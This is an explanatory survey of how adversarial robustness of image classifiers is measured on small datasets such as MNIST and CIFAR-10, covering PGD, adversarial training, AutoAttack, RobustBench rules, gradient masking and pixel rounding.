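# Evaluating adversarial robustness across small image datasets: dataset choice, transfer and statistical comparison

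## What robust accuracy measures, and two meanings of transfer

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an image classifier to keep its correct answer when an attacker changes the image slightly. Most of these classifiers are neural networks, which take an image as a list of pixel values and return a label such as "7" or "frog". They do very well on ordinary test images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change, often too small for a person to see, can switch the label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. In their most extreme case, Carlini and Wagner changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel and still made Inception v3, a network for large photographs, return the wrong label.

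Much robustness research uses small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), and animals and everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Convenience is a large part of the reason. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) attributes MNIST's popularity to its size, which lets researchers check and prototype an algorithm quickly.

### The threat model and its budget

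Measuring robustness requires a definition of "slightly". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that every defence should come with a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

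In the standard benchmarks, the attacker tries to cause any wrong label and has full knowledge of the system. In such a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Carlini and colleagues defend this pessimistic assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that no one should rely on keeping a system's design secret.

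The remaining part of the threat model is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

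The two budgets allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could move a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 by about 2.3/255 each. The L∞ budget permits moving all of them by 8/255, which gives a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so a score under one norm cannot replace a score under the other. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that if a defence claims robustness only within some L2 budget, a successful L∞ attack is useful to know about but does not disprove the claim.

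### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share on which the network is correct for every allowed change. For a network f and test images x with correct labels y:

clean accuracy = share of test images with f(x) = y

robust accuracy at ε = share of test images with f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

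The network must classify an image correctly for every change δ within the budget, so a single successful change makes the image count as an error. The budget includes δ = 0, so an image the network misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Random noise is a poor substitute for this worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches deliberately may find one immediately.

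Some papers report the average size of the smallest change that fools the network, instead of the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack at a fixed budget ε. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, describes both kinds of measure. They can disagree, because the average rises if a few images become very hard to attack, even when the share at ε stays the same.

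### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can try every change within the budget, so evaluators search for one that makes the network misclassify the image. The basic search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it both to attack networks and to train them. PGD relies on the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. With an L∞ budget, the search runs as follows.

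1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For each value, the sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
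5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then look at the label.

As a formula, with θ for the network's parameters, L for the loss and Π for the projection:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps, ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. A pixel with value 120 may then range from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 117 and raising it always increases the loss. The first five steps move it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128, and it is still at 128 after the seventh. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

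A search like this can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though an image with a higher loss exists elsewhere in the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

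### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced that average with the average of the worst case:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. Because this changes the network, PGD has to run again for each batch. Danskin's theorem justifies the procedure for smooth functions and exact maxima, but real networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In practice, the support for the method is therefore empirical, since the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

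An MNIST network with ordinary training scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3, while one with adversarial training scored 98.8% and 95.6%. The strength of the inner search also matters, because at large ε networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to FGSM and showed no robustness against PGD.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which compares ways to adapt existing networks for robustness, used ten search steps per image and reports that this takes about ten times as much computing time as ordinary training. Small datasets are therefore especially attractive for robustness work.

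### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, so a better attack can only lower the estimate.

Mądry and colleagues' own measurements show the bound moving while the network stays the same. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10 it was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The last figure is the most informative of the CIFAR-10 ones, and true robust accuracy may still be lower. (Clean accuracy there was 87.3%, so the twenty-step attack succeeded on roughly 48% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Papers that report a "success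 rate" often mean a figure of this second kind.)

The bound can be far from the true robust accuracy. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trained a second network on the output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of images on the defended networks. Carlini and colleagues describe gradient masking as a common cause of such overestimates. A defence hides the gradients that an attack needs, so the search fails even though adversarial examples still exist. They recommend adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the specific defence being tested.

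Computing the exact robust accuracy is impractical for large networks. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for L∞ and L2 budgets even for single-layer networks. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed change can alter a label, but this bound is often far below the true figure. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, therefore reports only upper bounds. It uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which gave lower figures than the original papers for almost all the models that Croce and colleagues tested. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD may hold for a well-tuned search, but not all the PGD runs in published papers have been well tuned.

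### The datasets

The table lists the five small datasets and, for comparison, ImageNet, a large photograph dataset that is the usual next step up. Budgets are on the 0–1 scale.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Channels | Classes | Training images | Test images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | 1 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | L∞ 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags | 28 × 28 | 1 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | None on RobustBench |
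| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | 32 × 32 | 3 | 10 | 73,257 (plus 531,131 extra) | 26,032 | None on RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | L∞ 8/255; L2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, people, objects and scenes | 32 × 32 | 3 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | L∞ 8/255; L2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of many kinds | Varies by model | 3 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | L∞ 4/255 |

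The CIFAR and ImageNet budgets are the ones RobustBench uses, and they are still current. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy is lost in gaining robustness, drew 98 models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at L∞ 8/255 and 20 from the one at L2 0.5. RobustBench has no leaderboard for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or SVHN. The MNIST budget is the one that Mądry and colleagues used. For Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, readers have to look up ε in each study, and a score means little without it. The MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 one, for reasons related to the images themselves. The units are easy to confuse because Mądry and colleagues write "0.3" for MNIST, on the 0–1 scale, and "8" for CIFAR-10, on the 0–255 scale.

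Some details of these datasets affect how to read a score. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) states that the first 5,000 MNIST test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so an evaluator who attacks only the first thousand to save time gets an easier sample than the full test set. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues) reports that SVHN's extra training images are easier than the rest. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times the classes, so each class has 500 training and 100 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

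ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each image has roughly 100 times as many pixels (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The labels of its 100,000 official test images are not public (*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, 2026), so the 50,000 validation images serve as the test set.

### Two meanings of transfer

With several models and several datasets in play, researchers use the word "transfer" for two unrelated things.

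In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. This works often enough to matter, and the attacker doesn't need the second model's parameters. Mądry and colleagues trained a second copy of their CIFAR-10 network from a different random start, made adversarial examples on the copy with seven steps of PGD, and tested the original network on them. It classified 64.2% correctly, compared with 50.0% when they ran the same attack on it directly. Both numbers are upper bounds on the original network's robust accuracy, but the transfer attack's bound is 14 points looser.

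Robustness transfer concerns a single model that is moved to a new dataset. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a robust network contains robust feature extractors, the layers that turn pixels into useful patterns, and that a new classifier on top of them inherits the robustness. *CARTL* (2021) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layers on CIFAR-10. Retraining just the final layer gave poor accuracy on CIFAR-10, which also lowered robustness because many images were misclassified before any attack. Retraining a few more layers improved both. The open question in such experiments is how much of the robustness learned on the source dataset carries over to the target.

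A third kind of experiment looks similar but involves no transfer of either sort. The researcher trains a new network from scratch on each dataset and compares the scores, so neither adversarial examples nor parameters pass from one network to the other. Mądry and colleagues did this when they reported 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10. The two networks shared only the training method, while the architecture, the budget and the number of attack steps differed along with the images. Because the experiment did not test transfer, the 43-point gap cannot show that robustness fails to carry over from MNIST to CIFAR-10. Lessons about training from scratch also do not automatically apply to adapted networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* treats the two as separate settings for this reason, and points out that earlier benchmarks of architectures and training strategies had covered only training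 from scratch.

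## How benchmarks choose datasets, attacks and entrants

For most of the 2010s, the researchers who proposed a defence also measured its robust accuracy, choosing the dataset, budget and attack themselves. Because weak attacks overstate robustness, published figures tended to be too high, even when the researchers were honest. With benchmarks such as RobustBench, researchers no longer make most of these choices for their own defences.

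### Why self-reported scores failed

Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, summarises *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an early audit he wrote with Anish Athalye and David Wagner. (Obfuscated gradients are a form of gradient masking.) They found that over half of the defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed significantly more robustness than they delivered. If a defence was claimed to be robust on MNIST and another dataset, they attacked it only on the larger one, so a defence that held on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10 got no credit for MNIST.

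A common mistake was to test a new defence only with attacks that already existed. Carlini compares this to a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. After someone publishes an attack that shifts the letters back by 13, the designer changes the shift to 14. The published attack now fails, but the cipher is no harder to break. Of the more than 200 defence papers he had counted by then, well over half had already "solved" the problem of resisting existing attacks.

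A defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed to break that particular defence, but inventors are not always good at attacking their own work. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences. Croce and colleagues note that several of the original papers included adaptive attacks that failed to expose the weakness.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, looked for more mechanical causes. PGD needs a step size, and a bad choice can make the search fail. The usual loss can also leave PGD with no gradient to follow. Most papers ran only PGD or something weaker, so one such failure was enough to mislead readers. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which has no settings for the evaluator to tune.

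The evaluation covered 49 published networks. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the defence's inventors had already attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Some papers had used only part of the test set, so the smallest differences mean little, but sampling can't explain drops of 30 points.

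### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

1. **APGD on the cross-entropy loss.** Auto-PGD (APGD) is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps of 2ε and reviews its progress at fixed points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has stopped improving.
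2. **APGD on the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss.** This attack makes nine runs, each pushing the image towards one of the nine wrong classes that the network rates highest.
3. **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas APGD looks for the highest loss within the budget. It also tries nine wrong classes.
4. **Square Attack.** This is a random search that uses no gradients. It needs only the network's output scores and queries the network up to 5,000 times per image.

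The DLR loss exists because of a numerical problem. A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and cross-entropy depends on how large those scores are. If the network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single label. The DLR loss divides the scale out:

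DLR = − (z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the logits are 10, 6 and 2, and the network is right. The loss is −4/8 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if the logits are 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000. (AutoAttack uses a variant of the formula that aims at one chosen wrong class.)

The table gives robust accuracy under each attack alone for four of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. Two are the adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues released. One of the others uses Controlling Neural Level Sets, another way of training a network to be robust, and the other uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

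| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Neural Level Sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
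| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

An evaluation using only the cross-entropy loss would have found the Neural Level Sets network almost invulnerable. FAB failed on every image of the k-winners network. Square Attack did at least as well as any of the other three attacks on all nine MNIST networks, but was usually the weakest on CIFAR-10. Using only gradient-based attacks therefore changes the robustness estimate little on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but can overstate robustness by a couple of percentage points on MNIST.

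### What RobustBench accepts

Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each RobustBench entry themselves. An entry needs a public paper, and the submitter has to share the trained network, although not necessarily with the public. Croce and colleagues also temporarily accept submitters' own AutoAttack scores, but mark them as unverified and may remove them if the submitter never shares the network.

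Croce and colleagues exclude some kinds of defence from their benchmark because a standard attack would give misleading scores for them. One kind is networks whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that first round pixel values to a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient doesn't show an attack how to change the image. They say they know of no defence that relies solely on zero gradients and reaches competitive robustness.

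They also exclude networks with any randomness in their output, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, since computing gradients through such a loop is very hard or takes a great deal of computation. According to the project's description at RobustBench, some defences that break these rules do come with provable guarantees. Croce and colleagues accept that their rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to open entry and promise to relax the rules if someone finds a standard way to test the excluded defences.

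### How adaptive attacks correct an entry

The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has produced. Anyone can submit a stronger attack. AutoAttack raises a warning if Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. An attacker with gradients should do at least as well as one without, so such a drop suggests gradient masking.

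The k-winners network triggered this warning because Square Attack lowered its accuracy more than 10 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. Croce and colleagues therefore reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, compared with 52.4% in the original paper.

Some corrections involve add-ons to already robust networks. MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's internal features, in the hope of removing the attacker's influence with them. Stable Neural ODE adds a block designed to pull disturbed features back to a stable point. The table uses scores from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards in April 2026, all at L∞ 8/255.

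| Entry | Dataset | Original network | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

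In all four cases, the add-on produced an apparent gain of one to five points, which a better attack eliminated. For MeanSparse, that attack was APGD with BPDA, which replaces an operation that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For Stable Neural ODE, it was a transfer attack generated on the original network. None of the three MeanSparse entries has the automatic warning, so an AutoAttack result without a warning is weaker evidence of robustness for a network with unusual components than for a plain one.

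### Why randomised defences need a separate ranking

A randomised network can give the same image different labels on different runs, so the usual definition of robust accuracy doesn't give a single result. If a network labels an attacked image correctly nine times out of ten, its average score on that image over many runs is 90%. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one error. Whether the image counts as robust therefore depends on which attacker the evaluator assumes.

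The attack also has to change for randomised networks. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at each step, dropped FAB, shortened Square Attack and reported the mean of five runs. All nine of their results were below the published figures, seven by more than 10 points.

One of these networks, JEM-10, illustrates how a ranking can mislead when it combines figures from different protocols. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 47.6%, slightly above the 47.0% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, JEM-10 scored 9.9% and the adversarially trained network scored 44.0%.

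The problem has persisted with newer defences. Diffusion purification uses a randomised image generator to clean each image before the network classifies it. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a preprint on evaluation practice, that the defence's robustness collapsed when Kassis and colleagues (2025) computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness, and that a second group independently confirmed this. A high score for a randomised defence therefore needs an independent test before it is good evidence of robustness, and even then it should be listed separately.

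### Which datasets researchers use

CIFAR-10 dominates every available count, although each count covers a different literature. Croce and Hein's main table has 46 results from defence papers at leading conferences up to early 2020. Of these, 33 are for CIFAR-10, nine for MNIST, and two each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They looked only at those four datasets, so their table can't show how often researchers used SVHN or Fashion-MNIST.

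Two more counts cover networks on the RobustBench leaderboards for L∞ and L2 attacks. Croce and colleagues had listed 81 entries for CIFAR-10, 14 for CIFAR-100 and six for ImageNet by 2021. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* found 118, 38 and 30. CIFAR-10's share of these entries had fallen from 80% to 63%. Both counts include only networks that met the entry rules, and a single paper can supply several.

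Croce and colleagues don't explain why MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN have no leaderboard, saying only that they intend to add datasets that become widely accepted. Their paper does use SVHN to test whether CIFAR-10 networks can detect unfamiliar images. MNIST's absence is more likely due to closely grouped scores than to lack of use. Croce and Hein's table has results for nine MNIST networks, more than for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet together, and eight of the nine scored between 82.9% and 94.0%.

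Without a leaderboard, readers have to compare figures from separate papers, and may be tempted to compare across datasets as well. Carlini gives an example of how obviously unfair this is, in which a simple multilayer network is judged better than a ResNet, a much stronger design, because the first scores 99% on MNIST and the second 95% on CIFAR. He used the example to criticise what he called the most common comparison in the literature, where papers set a new defence's score under old attacks beside an older defence's score under adaptive attacks. In both comparisons, the second system was tested under harder conditions.

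### The best current results

The highest confirmed score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at L∞ 8/255 is 73.71%, from a 2024 study of scaling and human perception. At the start of April 2026, RobustBench listed no entry newer than 2024, so its top score is no longer the best published result.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports higher figures on both CIFAR datasets. It uses a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, whereas earlier record-holders used WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks.

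| Dataset and budget | Leaderboard: robust | Leaderboard: clean | Later or unlisted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 74.97% robust, 95.76% clean (Wu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 44.07% robust, 82.45% clean (Wu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12%, AutoAttack only | 78.80% | 11.4 points above the previous record (Wang) |

Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves. Their figures are plausible because their network has none of the components that usually defeat the attack, but the figures lack the independent check that a leaderboard entry gets. The 3.9-point improvement they claim on CIFAR-10 is over an entry at 71.07%. Their lead over the 73.71% entry is about 1.3 points, and a statistical test is needed to judge whether a gap of that size is real.

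The paper's title also gives the architecture more credit than the results support. After 2,000 passes over the data, its smaller transformer scored 71.31% and the comparable WideResNet 70.69%. A larger transformer reached 72.17%, which rose to 74.97% with training five times longer.

The ImageNet figure, 62.12%, is less certain. It comes from another MeanSparse network, and adaptive attacks lowered MeanSparse results by more than two points on both CIFAR leaderboards. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports a much larger gain from a transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection. If the record it beat was the 59.56% that led the leaderboard in mid-2024, the new figure is about 71%.

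Extra training data also complicates these comparisons. The 73.71% network trained with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set, but the leaderboard lists it as using no extra data, evidently because that column excludes generated images. *VanillaBench* reports that 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 L∞ entries use additional data, a figure that therefore understates how many trained on more than the original 50,000 images.

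### The clean accuracy that robust networks give up

A leaderboard lists the clean accuracy of each robust network, but not what an ordinary network would have scored. *VanillaBench* adds this comparison for all 186 networks. In the table, the "similar design" column compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a related architecture, and the last column includes only exact matches.

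| Leaderboard | Mean clean accuracy | Points below the best ordinary network | Points below a similar design | Points below the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary network overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that network may have a newer and better design. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but only ten of the 38 networks on CIFAR-100 have an exact match. The ordinary networks' scores come from published papers and public code, and their training recipes differ. Some robust networks trained on extra or synthetic images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, so even the last column may understate the loss.

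At the same budget, robust networks lost nearly twice as many points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. The ten networks with the highest AutoAttack scores on each dataset trail the best ordinary network by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.2 points on CIFAR-100. Someone who had seen only the CIFAR-10 results could easily conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness had almost disappeared.

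### The case for small datasets

Small datasets make careful testing feasible. If none of its attacks succeeds on an image, AutoAttack uses up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries on that image. Croce and Hein tested all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images this way, but only 1,000 images for ImageNet. Adversarial training takes even more compute. With the compute needed to train one robust ImageNet network, a group can train many on CIFAR-10, vary one ingredient at a time and repeat the runs.

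Using the same dataset for years also makes old and new results comparable. The network that Mądry and colleagues released scores 44.04% on the current leaderboard, and the best confirmed entry scores 73.71%. Both were tested on the same images with the same budget and the same four attacks, so easier images or weaker attacks can't explain the 30-point rise. SVHN and Fashion-MNIST have no comparable record, and neither would a new dataset.

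The trained networks may be the most valuable part. Croce and colleagues collected more than 80 in a public library, where a researcher can load one with two lines of code. Dozens of networks test a new attack much better than the two per dataset that researchers tended to use before, to which some attacks may have overfitted. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points, too little to tell which is better in general.

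Benchmarks also let researchers look for patterns across many networks. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on variants of the dataset, including newly collected images of the same classes. They also found that L∞ robustness varied widely between classes and was especially poor for deer.

The best results on small images now take a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues trained their best network for 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. That is about 43 hours of continuous use at the speed they report, if an epoch covers 50,000 images. Smaller experiments are still worthwhile. In 2022, a ResNet-18, one of the smallest designs on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, reached 52.48% robust accuracy without extra data, eight points above Mądry and colleagues' much larger network.

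## How the distribution of pixel values affects robustness

Adversarially trained networks resist much larger L∞ changes on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, while CIFAR-10 pixel values are spread over the whole range.

### Why rounding protects black-and-white images

Suppose every pixel in an image is exactly 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the attacker may change each one by less than 0.5. Black pixels then stay below 0.5 and white pixels stay above it, so a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 recovers the original image. Its robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy, even without adversarial training.

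MNIST comes close to meeting this condition. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can push a pixel across 0.5 only if it starts in that middle range, which holds about 47 of the 784 pixels. The same paper reports that an ordinary network with rounded inputs had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box iterated FGSM attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error rate of 10.7% under their strongest PGD attack.

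The 11.4% may be too low, because rounding can mask gradients. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, used BPDA to avoid this problem. Under attack, their ordinary MNIST network scored zero without rounding and 75.39% with it. Retraining the network on rounded images raised the score to 80.91%. Rounding still helps a great deal, but less than the earlier figure suggests.

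Chen and colleagues also proved robustness for some images by listing every rounded image that an attacker could produce from each one and checking that the network classified them all correctly. This worked for 96.43% of the MNIST test set at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, it worked for only 4.31%, mainly because nearly all the other images had too many possible versions to check. The evidence that rounding improves robustness at ε = 0.3 therefore comes mostly from failed attacks.

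Adversarial training can also lead a network to learn thresholding by itself. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold, so changes that keep the pixel below it don't affect the output. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that simply adding a thresholding layer gave nearly the best MNIST robustness at the time for ε = 0.1, and concludes that thresholding mainly helps on datasets that are almost binary.

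A network can therefore score well on MNIST by exploiting the L∞ budget and the near-binary pixels, without becoming more broadly robust. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, rotating the digits by 20° before the attack cut the accuracy of both the rounding network and Mądry and colleagues' network to 65%, although each misclassified fewer than 5% of the rotated digits without an attack. Also flipping five random pixels reduced both to below 50%. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) similarly criticises an MNIST defence for overfitting to the L∞ norm, remaining highly vulnerable to L2 changes and doing little better than simple rounding.

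Rounding pixel values can even erase changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a thresholded MNIST model that resists L∞ changes of up to about 0.5. Some changes of that size make people label the digit differently, but rounding makes the original and changed images identical, so the model confidently gives both the original label.

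### Why rounding fails on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has no such gap between dark and light pixels, so rounding loses either detail or protection. On the 0–255 scale, 16 evenly spaced levels are 17 steps apart. An attacker with a budget of 8 can push a value to a neighbouring level unless it sits exactly on a level, as only 16 of the 256 possible values do. With two levels, the attacker can affect only the 16 values from 120 to 135, but each affected value moves from one end of the scale to the other, and the image has only eight colours.

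The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for rounding to two levels without retraining. The budgets differ between datasets, so the useful comparison is between columns within a row.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, rounded | Robust, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.17% | 0.00% | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 98.40% | 92.72% | 98.18% | 97.32% |
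| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 91.18% | 0.00% | 77.18% | 38.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 86.26% | 71.53% | 82.68% | 66.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 95.01% | 4.20% | 38.30% | 18.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 87.25% | 45.50% | 74.59% | 34.30% |

On CIFAR-10, rounding pixel values to two levels lowered the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by 11 points. With 16 levels, robust accuracy was 47.11%, less than two points higher than without rounding. Rounding also lowered the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network on Fashion-MNIST, even though that dataset has the same image format as MNIST.

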